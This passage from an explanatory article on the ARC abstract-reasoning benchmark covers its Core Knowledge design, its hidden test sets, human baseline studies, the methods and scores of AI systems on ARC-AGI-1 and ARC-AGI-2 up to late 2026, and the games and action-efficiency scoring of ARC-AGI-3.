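. . . R . .             . G G . . .             . G . . . .

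. G . R . .
```

The rule "copy out the largest shape" fits both examples, so the answer to the test is a column of four green cells, on a grid four cells high and one cell wide. After seeing only Example 1, a solver might think the rule is "copy out the blue shape". That rule fits Example 1, but for Example 2 it gives a single blue cell instead of the red shape. "Copy out the leftmost shape" fails in the same way.

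The rule "copy out the bent shape" also fits both examples, but it would give the blue shape as the answer. A careful designer would add a third example to exclude this rule. Without that example, the solver may need the second attempt.

A person sees three shapes here at a glance. The task file contains only rows of digits from 0 to 9, one digit for each colour, so the top row of Example 1 might read 1 1 0 0 0 0. To find the rule, a program needs some notion that neighbouring cells of the same colour form an object, and that one object can be larger than another.

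### What solvers are supposed to know already

These notions are part of what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others call Core Knowledge, which people have at birth or acquire very early. Chollet lists four groups of them that ARC tasks may use:

- **Objects.** Cells that touch or share a colour can form an object. An object continues to exist when another one covers part of it or when stray cells obscure it. Objects can also affect each other by contact, as when a shape slides until it hits another or a line bounces off an obstacle.
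- **Goals.** The grids show no movement, but people can often read the input and output as the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line finding its way round obstacles to a target.
- **Number.** Solvers may have to count objects, sort them by size, find the most common one, or add and subtract. The quantities stay below about ten.
- **Geometry and topology.** These tasks involve lines, rectangles, symmetry, rotation, enlargement, copying, connecting points, and being inside or outside something.

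Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, sorted 75 of the public training tasks by the main concept each needs. They counted 31 for geometry and pattern, 20 for objects, 15 for number and 9 for goals. Chollet thought solvers might manage without the concept of goals, though it would probably help.

The tasks contain no words, pictures of real things or facts about the world. ARC Prize explains that a question written in English would disadvantage people who don't know English and any AI system not trained on large amounts of text.

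Leaving out language makes the comparison fairer, but people and machines still don't start with the same experience. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say that children typically acquire these notions before age four, by which time they have spent thousands of hours looking at and handling objects. Chollet also conceded in 2019 that psychologists had not settled which knowledge is innate, and that ARC might not capture it well.

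### How the tests try to prevent preparation

Each task has its own rule. This guards against builders programming in a method for one type of puzzle, as Evans did with ANALOGY, and means a system can't succeed by storing the answers to old tasks. People wrote most of the tasks by hand, because if a single program had generated them all, developers could have reconstructed it and solved every task at once. Chollet still worried that, with only 1,000 tasks, many might share the same ideas.

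Each puzzle gives only a few examples so that a system cannot learn its rule through sheer volume of practice. Three examples are far too few to fill a lookup table like the one for the ball-and-bat game. But developers can still train a system on other puzzles of the same kind. Chollet tried to choose tasks that would be hard to generate artificially, though developers later produced practice puzzles in bulk.

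Hidden test sets are a defence against contamination, which means that test tasks, or close relatives of them, were in a model's training data. They also stop developers from studying the tasks themselves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* and its launch announcement for the second version give these sizes:

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Anyone |
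| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Anyone |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize, and potentially companies whose models it tests |
| Private | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize only |

Developers train their systems on the training tasks, which also introduce the Core Knowledge notions, and check their progress on the public evaluation tasks. ARC Prize needs two hidden sets because companies run commercial models on their own servers. To test such a model, ARC Prize has to send the tasks to the company, which might keep a copy. In the yearly competition, entrants instead submit their whole program, which runs offline on Kaggle's computers, so the private tasks never leave those computers.

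Entrants can learn a little about the hidden tasks from their scores, for example when they change one part of a program and its score rises. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that entrants received some 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks during the four competitions from 2020 to 2024. During the 2025 competition, entrants saw only their semi-private scores. ARC Prize calculated the private scores, which decided the ranking, after the competition closed.

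Limits on computing guard against brute-force search. A programmer can write a set of simple operations, such as "rotate", "crop" and "recolour", and have a computer try combinations until one reproduces all the examples. With 100 operations there are 100 million sequences of four, which a computer can check without any insight into the puzzle. In 2025, each competition entry had four graphics processors for twelve hours to solve 240 tasks, or three minutes per task. ARC Prize valued this computing time at about $50, or roughly 20 cents a task. Entries also had no internet access, so they could not consult a larger model or send the tasks to anyone.

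These limits don't apply to commercial models. ARC Prize instead publishes each model's cost per task next to its score, so readers can at least see when a high score was expensive.

### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

Despite the limits, entries in the first competition still used brute-force search. The best entry in 2020 solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%, mostly with variations of brute-force search. Chollet and Knoop's team concluded that nearly half of the tasks might be solvable with computing power instead of abstract reasoning. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize removed every task that a 2020 entry had solved from the test sets.

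It also made the new tasks more complicated, with larger grids and more objects. A longer rule is much harder to find by search, because each additional step multiplies the number of combinations. With 100 operations, sequences of six are 10,000 times as numerous as sequences of four. Chollet and Knoop's team describe four kinds of complication:

- **Several rules at once.** In one task, the solver has to cut out a framed area, resize the coloured objects outside it and fit them into holes of the same shape.
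- **Steps that depend on earlier steps.** The solver places objects one after another, and the position of each one depends on where the previous one ended up.
- **Rules that depend on context.** The solver stacks shapes on the left or the right side of the grid, depending on the colour of their outlines.
- **Symbols that the task itself defines.** A few coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key. A shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle that has the same number of holes.

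The invented puzzle would be more like an ARC-AGI-2 task if the colour of one corner cell showed whether to copy the largest or smallest shape, and the solver then had to recolour the copy according to a key. Each part would still be simple, but the solver would have to discover all of them from the same few examples.

Unlike arrows, these symbols don't break the rule against cultural knowledge, because the solver learns what they mean from the task.

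ARC-AGI-2 also corrected a difference in difficulty between test sets. In the first version, the public evaluation tasks were easier than the private ones, so a drop in score from public to private was hard to interpret. In the second version, average human accuracy on the three test sets differs by no more than one percentage point. If a system does much better on the public tasks than on the hidden ones, its developers have probably fitted it to the public tasks.

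### How well do people do?

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, it reported that a "human panel" scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, while the average person scored 64.2% and 60%. The panel score is the share of tasks that enough people in a group solved, so a score of 100% does not mean that any one person solved every task.

For years, the main evidence of how well people do on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks came from two people, who scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every task. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of the 800 public tasks with 1,729 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Most participants received five randomly chosen tasks, with three attempts at each and no time limit. They earned $10, plus $1 if they had solved one task picked at random and described their solution adequately.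 About ten to twelve people tried each task.

| Public tasks in ARC-AGI-1 | Average success, one attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Tasks that at least one person solved in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% | 98.8% |
| Evaluation | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

The 64.2% that ARC Prize quotes is therefore people's average after three attempts, although machines get two. Their average after two attempts, 60.2%, is the fairer comparison. This figure is uncertain, because about a quarter of the people who started on the evaluation tasks dropped out. It would be 52.4% if they had failed all their remaining tasks, and 65.4% if they had solved them all.

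The average also combines very different people. On the evaluation tasks, about a third of participants solved everything they tried and a sixth solved nothing. LeGris and colleagues warn that the average shows how paid internet workers typically perform at that rate of pay, rather than what people are capable of. To measure capability, they prefer to count the tasks that at least one person solved, which was 790 of the 800.

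For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize did its own testing with 407 members of the public in San Diego, up to 34 at a time, in 90-minute sessions. It paid them $115–150 for coming and $5 for each task they solved. Over 515 sessions, they made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, many of which ARC Prize later discarded, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. For the tasks it kept, the success rate was 66%, or 75% if each task counts equally. Participants' performance was not clearly related to their jobs or their experience of mathematics, programming or puzzles, as one would hope for a test meant to need no special knowledge.

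These averages probably understate what the participants could have done with more time. Chollet and colleagues counted any puzzle viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping a hard one after a brief look counted as a failure. Participants had reason to skip hard puzzles because their time was limited and they earned $5 for each one they solved.

The simpler explanation for the 100% is that ARC Prize discarded the tasks that people couldn't solve. A task remained eligible only if at least two people solved it, or at least one of its test inputs, within two attempts. This proves that the remaining tasks are possible, but some may still be too hard for most people. If only one person in five can solve a task and nine people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is 56%, so the task would more likely than not remain eligible.

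The relevant human score depends on the claim. The panel score supports ARC Prize's claim that people can solve these puzzles, so a machine that fails them lacks something that at least some ordinary people have. But a machine that scores 80% on ARC-AGI-2 does far better than the average participant, though well short of the panel's 100%.

The evidence on solving times is also mixed. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people need an average of about 30 seconds for a task from the first version and about 5 minutes for one from the second. But participants in the San Diego sessions averaged only 2.7 minutes on the second version, and LeGris and colleagues' participants took much longer than 30 seconds on the first. They spent 4 minutes 19 seconds per attempt on its training tasks and 6 minutes 39 seconds on its evaluation tasks. Much of that time went on drawing the answer, but even their longer pauses,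 when they were presumably thinking, added up to more than a minute per attempt on tasks they solved. People do seem to need more thought for ARC-AGI-2, since they could solve many of the older tasks almost instantly, but a tenfold difference is probably an exaggeration.

Chollet expected that people would not get better at ARC with practice, since every task has a new rule. A study by Ahn and colleagues gives this some support. They gave each participant up to 75 training tasks, with three attempts at each. Forty people who worked under supervision solved about 90%, and 220 who worked online solved about 80%, after the researchers excluded those who solved ten or fewer. As participants progressed, they began drawing their answers sooner, but their accuracy fell slightly. They had apparently got used to the format without getting better at finding rules.

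Ahn and colleagues found that participants who failed a task often submitted identical grids, which suggests that they had settled on the same plausible but wrong rule.

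## How did AI systems come to solve the static ARC puzzles?

In 2020 the best program solved 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. By late 2026, commercial models solved nearly all the semi-private puzzles of both static versions, and free programs running offline on a small computer had come close to their scores. For Chollet's argument, it matters how much of this improvement came from knowledge and practice the builders supplied, and how much came from what the programs worked out on each new puzzle.

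### Searching through hand-written operations

The 2020 winner, who competed as icecuber, used a program that searched by brute force through combinations of operations from a hand-written list of grid operations. Most of the leading entries of that period also used this kind of search, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). When several combinations reproduced the examples, icecuber's program applied the simplest one to the test input. For a puzzle whose rule is "copy out the largest shape", a suitable combination would be "split the grid into shapes", "keep the largest" and "crop".

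A search like this needs no training and little computing power. But nearly all the insight comes from the programmer, who has studied the public puzzles and guessed which operations the hidden ones will need. The program only works out which of those operations to combine for each new puzzle. If the list has no operation for filling enclosed areas, the program will fail on a puzzle that requires one, unless it happens to build that operation out of others.

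### Language models that answer at once

Chollet and colleagues point out that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best ARC-AGI-1 score stayed at around 34%. The language models themselves did far worse. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles when researchers simply showed it the examples and asked for the answer, and in 2024 the much larger GPT-4o solved about 5% of the semi-private ones.

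These models wrote the answer grid immediately, one cell at a time, so they couldn't test a rule on the examples and try a different one if it failed. Their builders had given them very little information about ARC, but the models also did hardly any reasoning of their own about each puzzle.

GPT-4o did much better when it could make many attempts and have them checked against the puzzle's examples. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had it write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026), he kept only the programs that reproduced the examples. The method scored about 50% on public evaluation puzzles, which are easier than the hidden ones. It was still a search through programs, but the language model suggested plausible candidates, so nobody had to write a list of operations first.

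### Training on the puzzle itself

The winners of the 2024 competition let a language model keep learning while it worked on a puzzle. This is one kind of test-time adaptation, a general term for any way in which a system changes its behaviour or its weights during a new task. When the weights change, researchers call it test-time training. The winning team, the ARChitects, used it as follows:

1. Before the competition, they trained a language model on ARC puzzles until it could read grids as text and write grids as answers.
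2. For each hidden puzzle, the program made small exercises from the examples and trained the model on them for a short time.
3. The model then explored possible answer grids cell by cell, abandoning any that became too improbable.
4. The program showed the remaining candidates to the model in rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of the puzzle, and submitted those that the model rated as probable in all of them.

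The exercises in the second step come from hiding one example's output and asking the model to predict it from the other examples. A puzzle with three examples gives three exercises. Rotating and reflecting all the grids together gives eight versions of each, so there are 24 exercises before any recolouring.

The ARChitects scored 53.5% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1 within the competition's twelve-hour limit. Another team, MindsAI, reached 55.5% on the same set but did not publish its code, so it could not win a prize.

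The ARChitects built a good deal of knowledge about ARC into their system. They trained the model on the public puzzles and computer-generated variations of them, and they knew that a puzzle stays valid when all its grids are rotated. But the model had to infer the rules of the hidden puzzles from a few examples, and it changed its own weights to do so. Chollet's lookup table for the ball-and-bat game, by contrast, always uses the same measure of similarity.

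### OpenAI's o3

On 20 December 2024, two weeks after publishing the competition results, ARC Prize announced a much higher score for a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A reasoning model writes out its working before answering, so it can propose a rule, test it on the examples and reject it if it doesn't fit. ARC Prize tested the preview on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, using two different amounts of computation.

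The preview scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of $200 per puzzle according to Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% and used 172 times as much computing, which would cost about $34,000 per puzzle at the same rate. The higher score passed ARC Prize's 85% target, but only programs that ran offline on a small budget could win the prize.

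OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. Chollet had published them for that purpose, but the model was therefore already familiar with the format. It is unclear how much this helped, because nobody outside OpenAI could test the same model without that training. The preview still had to find the rule of each hidden puzzle, and it seems to have done this largely by producing an enormous amount of reasoning.

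The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different and much cheaper model. At its medium setting, it scored 53% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and under 3% on those of ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 thus restored the gap between people and machines, at least for models that customers could use.

More reasoning isn't always necessary. Chollet and colleagues found that, on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

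### Refinement loops

Reasoning models check their own work, but a program outside the model can make the checking more reliable. In a refinement loop, a system proposes a solution, then repeatedly tests and revises it. In December 2024, Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private puzzles with a loop that evolved Python functions. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* explains that Berman chose functions because a computer can run them on a puzzle's examples and verify the results. An answer grid alone can't be checked because the correct answer is secret.

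The language model first writes a batch of different functions. The program runs them on the examples, scores each by how much of the output it gets right, and sends the best ones back to the model with their errors. The model then writes improved versions. This repeats until a function reproduces every example or the budget runs out.

In 2025 Berman replaced the functions with instructions in plain English, which can express some rules more easily than code. His program tested the instructions by having a language model follow them on the example inputs. Another entrant, Eric Pang, kept Python but saved useful functions in a growing library, so a solution to one puzzle could help with the next. The company Poetiq had a model write code for each puzzle, run it and fix the errors, and then combined several independent runs, as The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty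 of relentless AI optimization* describes.

The table shows their scores on the semi-private sets and, where known, the cost per puzzle. Pang's figures are from *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026).

| System | Language model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman's English instructions | Grok 4 | 79.6% ($8.42) | 29.4% |
| Pang's function library | Grok 4 | 77.1% ($2.56) | 26.0% |
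| No outside loop | Gemini 3 Pro | | 31% ($0.81) |
| Poetiq's loop | Gemini 3 Pro | | 54% ($31) |

Poetiq's loop raised Gemini's score by 23 percentage points but made each puzzle 38 times as expensive. The model's weights did not change, so the loop must have drawn on abilities that the model already had but used unreliably.

A loop can still end with the wrong rule. If a puzzle's real rule is "copy out the largest shape", the rule "copy out the bent shape" may also fit every example, and checking it against the examples would then not reveal the error. People make the same mistake, as participants in Ahn and colleagues' study did when they submitted identical wrong grids.

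The builders of these loops contributed less knowledge of ARC than icecuber did. They told the model what the puzzles looked like and how to approach them, but left it to find the rules. But they designed the loops for ARC, where a program can test an idea on the examples that come with every puzzle. Chollet and colleagues describe the loops they had seen as specific to one domain, though they expect general versions wherever something can provide similar feedback.

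### Millions of practice puzzles

Commercial models were too large for the offline competition, where entrants had about 20 cents' worth of computing per puzzle. The 2025 winner was NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget. They scored 24.03% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2 with a language model of about four billion weights, which is small by commercial standards.

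NVARC used the ARChitects' method of training on each puzzle, but first prepared the model much more thoroughly. Other researchers had already shown that a language model could write programs that generate new puzzles. NVARC did this on a larger scale and trained its model on 3.26 million samples, counting rotated and otherwise altered copies.

Chollet had tried to prevent this kind of preparation by choosing puzzles that would be hard to generate. NVARC's model had to find the rule of each hidden puzzle, but before the competition it had trained on far more ARC puzzles than any person has attempted. It still failed three-quarters of the hidden puzzles, so the training did not reduce the test to a lookup exercise.

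In the same 2025 competition, the ARChitects also improved on their own method. Their new model filled in the cells of a grid in any order and revised its answer repeatedly, instead of writing the cells out from left to right. It came second on the private set, with 16.53%.

Additional practice puzzles do not always help. Nguyen and Trinh built a set of 12,000 rules and generated 95,993 puzzles from them. Each puzzle had to rule out a selection of similar rules and be unsolvable by any of twelve simple shortcuts, such as always copying one of the example outputs. They then trained NVARC's released model further on 1,920 real puzzle records, which raised its average score on the semi-private puzzles from 28.96% to 31.72%. Better scheduling of the computer's work raised it to 33.06%. Adding the artificial puzzles did not raise the score further.

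One possible reason is that the artificial puzzles differed too much from the real ones. The output grid had the same shape as the input in about 10% of the artificial puzzles' example pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. NVARC's model had also already trained on millions of samples, so another hundred thousand puzzles may have added little.

### Very small networks

Other researchers asked how much a network could do without first training it on text. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, appeared in mid-2025 and has 27 million weights, compared with the billions in a language model. Its brain-inspired design has two connected parts, one of which updates more slowly than the other. ARC Prize scored it at 32% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those of ARC-AGI-2.

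In August 2025, ARC Prize published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, which found that HRM's two-part design made little difference, because a standard network of the same size did nearly as well. The important part was an outer loop, in which the network repeatedly tries to improve its own answer.

ARC Prize also tested how much HRM gained from training on other puzzles. HRM normally trains on these and on the examples from the puzzles it will have to solve, with the test answers hidden. It scored 41% on the public evaluation set with both, and still scored 31% when ARC Prize removed the other puzzles. Most of its success therefore came from training on the examples from the test puzzles, much as in test-time training.

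Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) fits this finding. It drops the two-part design, keeps the loop and has only seven million weights. TRM starts with a first answer and working notes made of numbers. It updates the notes several times based on the puzzle, the current answer and the notes so far, then uses the updated notes to revise the answer. It can do this up to 16 times. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set and 8% on ARC-AGI-2's.

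A system called CompressARC starts with even less, just 76,000 random weights and the one puzzle it has to solve. For about 20 minutes on a home graphics card, it searches for the shortest description from which it can reconstruct the puzzle, then uses that description to produce its answer for the test input. A short description is likely to capture the puzzle's rule, an idea that resembles Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2's puzzles.

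CompressARC solved about the same percentage of the public evaluation puzzles as icecuber's search solved of the private set in 2020, though the public puzzles are easier. CompressARC had no list of operations and no practice puzzles, but its designers built in some knowledge of the format, such as that a rotated or recoloured puzzle should be treated like the original.

Small networks are also cheap to train. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one from scratch in an hour and a half for a total of 67 cents. It scored 44% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, and the same method scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, Hu (2026) treated each grid as a picture instead of a string of symbols, and combined training from scratch with further training on each test puzzle.

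These networks contain no information about the world outside ARC, so broad knowledge from the internet can't explain their scores. But most of them were trained extensively on ARC puzzles. Chollet distinguishes between a learner and the program it produces. Here the program is the finished network, which can do nothing but solve ARC puzzles, and the learner is the training method, which learns a good deal from very few examples.

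### Commercial models pass 85%

When ARC Prize published its analysis of the 2025 results on 5 December, the best commercial model it had verified without an outside loop was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle. Progress over the next year was very fast. These scores from ARC Prize's *Results* are for the semi-private sets:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
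|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Ten entries in ARC Prize's list score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. So many ties suggest the remaining errors come from one or two ambiguous or faulty puzzles, so the test can no longer distinguish between the best models. On ARC-AGI-2, the leading models score far higher than the average person in ARC Prize's San Diego sessions, but slightly below the human panel's 100%.

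Chollet and colleagues predicted in January 2026 that companies would build the benefits of outside loops into their own models. The scores are consistent with this prediction. Poetiq's loop had greatly improved Gemini 3 Pro's score, but by July a model could score above 90% without a loop. Extra reasoning also made less difference than it had for o3. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at its high setting and 90.4% at its maximum.

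It is hard to establish how much these models learned about ARC before a test. The public puzzles, and many people's solutions to them, have been on the internet for years, and companies rarely say how much they train a model on such puzzles. The models still have to find the rules of the hidden puzzles, and unlike NVARC's network or TRM, they can write software and prove theorems. Their high scores therefore can't come from having been built only for ARC, even if training on similar puzzles helped.

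### The offline competition in 2026

ARC Prize held its last competition on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, compared with NVARC's 24.03% on the same set a year earlier. Chen's score equals 109.5 of the 120 puzzles, a fraction that is possible because the competition now gives partial credit when a puzzle has more than one test input.

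The entries ran offline, so the winners could not look up the answers or consult a larger model. The winners also had to publish their code. Commercial models had passed 85% months earlier, but without the competition's limits on computing power.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top-ranked systems. It uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. Several copies of the model work on a puzzle independently, in separate workspaces, writing and testing programs. Another copy then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers. This is another refinement loop, but the model has more freedom to decide what to try and how to test it.

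Much of the work went into fitting the model onto the competition's computer. The model has more than 100 billion weights, divided among many specialised parts called experts, only a few of which are active at a time. Frieder removed some of the experts and stored the rest at very low precision, using three bits per weight. To save time, a smaller model predicted the next few words, and the large one checked them all at once. Frieder also used records of the system's own runs for further training by reinforcement learning.

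These results are directly comparable because other entrants used the same computer and the competition's public leaderboard is based on the 120 semi-private puzzles. The results come from Frieder, Faisal, and Nguyen and Trinh, and from Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

| System | Semi-private score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|
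| NVARC's released model, average of several runs | 28.96% |
| NVARC combined with AlexNot, a program without neural networks | 31.53% |
| Network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch | 35.69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with programs to check its answers | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with a tool that checks programs | 56.67% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as Frieder's group of coding agents | 87.22% |

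Better open models explain part of the improvement since 2025. ARC Prize measured 42.4% for Qwen3.8-27B without the competition's time limit, well above anything NVARC's model achieved. But Nguyen and Trinh got only 26.81% when they first ran it within the limit. The computer could produce about 62,000 tokens for each test input, enough for one long attempt but not two. They capped the model's thinking, gave every puzzle a first attempt before allowing any second one, and had the model write a program to check each answer. These changes accounted for most of the rise to 44.03%, while training on the model's own correct reasoning contributed less.

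The two groups that started from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored more than 30 points apart. Frieder's agents, compression and training all differed from Nguyen and Trinh's, so the total scores can't show which difference mattered most. Frieder concludes that no single component was responsible.

Frieder's system started with the ability to program and practice in the puzzle format, but it had to find the rule of each hidden puzzle by writing and testing programs. The network with 76 million weights started with less because it was trained from scratch. It still beat NVARC's released model on the same puzzles with about a fiftieth as many weights, so a system can do moderately well on ARC-AGI-2 without being trained on billions of words.

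AlexNot takes the opposite approach, because Nicky Case and Nora Danger wrote all its knowledge by hand. It has pattern-matchers for Core Knowledge notions and searches for a short program that accounts for the examples. It holds many candidate programs at once, alters them and keeps the better ones. People can read every step of its reasoning.

On its own, AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles (16 of 120), at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger compare this with the top three private scores of 2025, but the comparison favors AlexNot because builders can study the public puzzles and not the private ones. The result is still surprisingly good for a program of this kind, because ARC Prize had removed from the ARC-AGI-2 test sets every puzzle that a brute-force entry solved in 2020.

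The benefit of adding AlexNot to NVARC is less certain. The combination scored 2.6 points above NVARC's average, but Nguyen and Trinh found that scores from repeated runs of the same NVARC system had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. A single run of the combined system could have scored that much higher by luck.

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues thought that engineering was the main obstacle to reaching the accuracy the prize required on these puzzles, but that reaching it efficiently would require "fundamental science and new ideas". Less than a year later, four teams reached that accuracy on the same small computer that had limited NVARC to 24%. Judging by Frieder's system, a better open model and a careful combination of known techniques were enough for most of the improvement.

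## Why did ARC turn to games in its third version, and how are they scored?

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games, in March 2026. The project began as a criticism of games, but Chollet objected specifically to games that developers could prepare their systems for. In 2019 he had already suggested testing systems on games their developers had never seen.

Static puzzles also leave out much of what people do when they face something unfamiliar. An ARC-AGI-2 solver gets all the evidence at the start and never has to decide what to find out next. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, says a test made of separate questions and answers can't measure planning, exploration or how well someone works out the goal.

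Games also suit Chollet's definition of intelligence better than the static puzzles, which held experience fixed. In a game, the tester can count how many actions a player needs before it succeeds. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes this as measuring how efficiently a player turns information from the game into a working strategy.

### How these games differ from chess and Dota

Kamradt shares Chollet's objection that developers know popular games in advance and can give their systems almost unlimited practice at them. He adds that earlier game tests had no standard measure of performance.

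ARC Prize responded by making its own games and hiding most of them. According to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, ARC Prize hired eleven game developers, who had to avoid anything resembling an existing video game. It used the program-length test described earlier to look for games that were too similar to each other. Each game has a four-character code, such as ls20, because a descriptive name might reveal what to do.

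The games rely on much the same Core Knowledge as the static puzzles, but with simple physics, such as gravity and bouncing, in place of number concepts. They contain no letters, digits or pictures of real things, and a player can't assume that green means "go". A chess program starts with the rules. ARC Prize tells players only which actions are available and that they should try to win, so they have to work out what counts as winning.

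The third version has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for the yearly competition. In ARC-AGI-2, public tasks outnumbered private ones by about ten to one, and developers could use the public tasks as templates for millions of practice puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the new public games as a demonstration. The hidden games are harder, and most of their mechanics do not appear in the public ones. Lukas Donkers, one of the designers, told Push to Talk that a system trained on the public games probably wouldn't do well on the hidden ones because they are "too unique and dissimilar".

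ARC Prize leaves scores on the public games off its official leaderboard. To show how uninformative these scores can be, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 games by replaying moves people had made.

Developers could still train a model on thousands of games of their own in the same style, as NVARC did with puzzles. ARC Prize tries to limit this by testing models that companies sell for general use. It also asks the companies whether they trained on ARC, but it has to rely on their answers.

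### What happens in a turn

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. It may see several grids one after another if something moves across the screen. It then chooses one action. A game can use up to five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell, though most players will have only some of these. Nothing changes while the player is thinking, so quick reactions don't help.

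In ls20, the player moves around a map and has to bring a symbol to another object, but the symbol must first change until it matches. A newcomer doesn't know any of this. The game therefore requires all four abilities that *ARC-AGI-3* sets out to test:

- **Exploration:** pressing keys and visiting parts of the map to see what happens.
- **Modelling:** working out what changes the symbol, and how.
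- **Goal-setting:** realising that the symbol has to match the object, although nothing on the screen explains this.
- **Planning and execution:** finding a route that makes the right changes in the right order, and correcting it if something unexpected happens.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is a deliberately easy tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far, and the designers avoided games that repeat one idea on a larger scale. This makes the later levels a better test than the new levels in CoinRun, which came from the same generator as the practice levels.

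A preview in summer 2025 showed that some early game designs were too easy to solve by trying things almost at random. The winning entry in the preview competition used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture. It completed 18 levels but took 255,964 actions.

For the full version, ARC Prize ran random players for up to a million steps and required that they never complete any level after the first. It also mapped the states a player could reach in each level and estimated the chance of a random win, with a target of at most 1 in 10,000. The first level of the game ls20 misses that target, with a chance of 1 in 355. ARC Prize accepts occasional lucky wins on first levels, which count least towards the score.

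### From actions to a score

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). It depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions it takes compared with people. For each completed level, the score is:

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here h is the human baseline, the number of actions that a typical successful person needed, and a is the number the AI took. An unfinished level scores 0. The score for a game with n levels, of which the AI completes the first k, is:

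G = min[ (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + … + n×Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) ]

The second part is a weighted average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. The first part caps the game's score at the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the average of all the game scores.

Suppose a game has five levels. The AI completes three and fails the fourth, so it never reaches the fifth.

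| Level | Weight | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | – | failed | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | – | not reached | 0% | 0 |

The last column adds up to 3 and the weights to 15, so the AI scores 20% on the game, although it completed three of the five levels and was as efficient as people on one of them. The limit for completing three levels is 6/15, or 40%, so it doesn't lower the score.

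Squaring the ratio accounts for much of the low score. Without it, levels 1 and 3 would score 50% each and the game 27%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks 50% is too generous for a player that needs twice as many actions as a person. Squaring penalizes brute force severely, since a player that takes ten times as many actions as a person earns only 1%.

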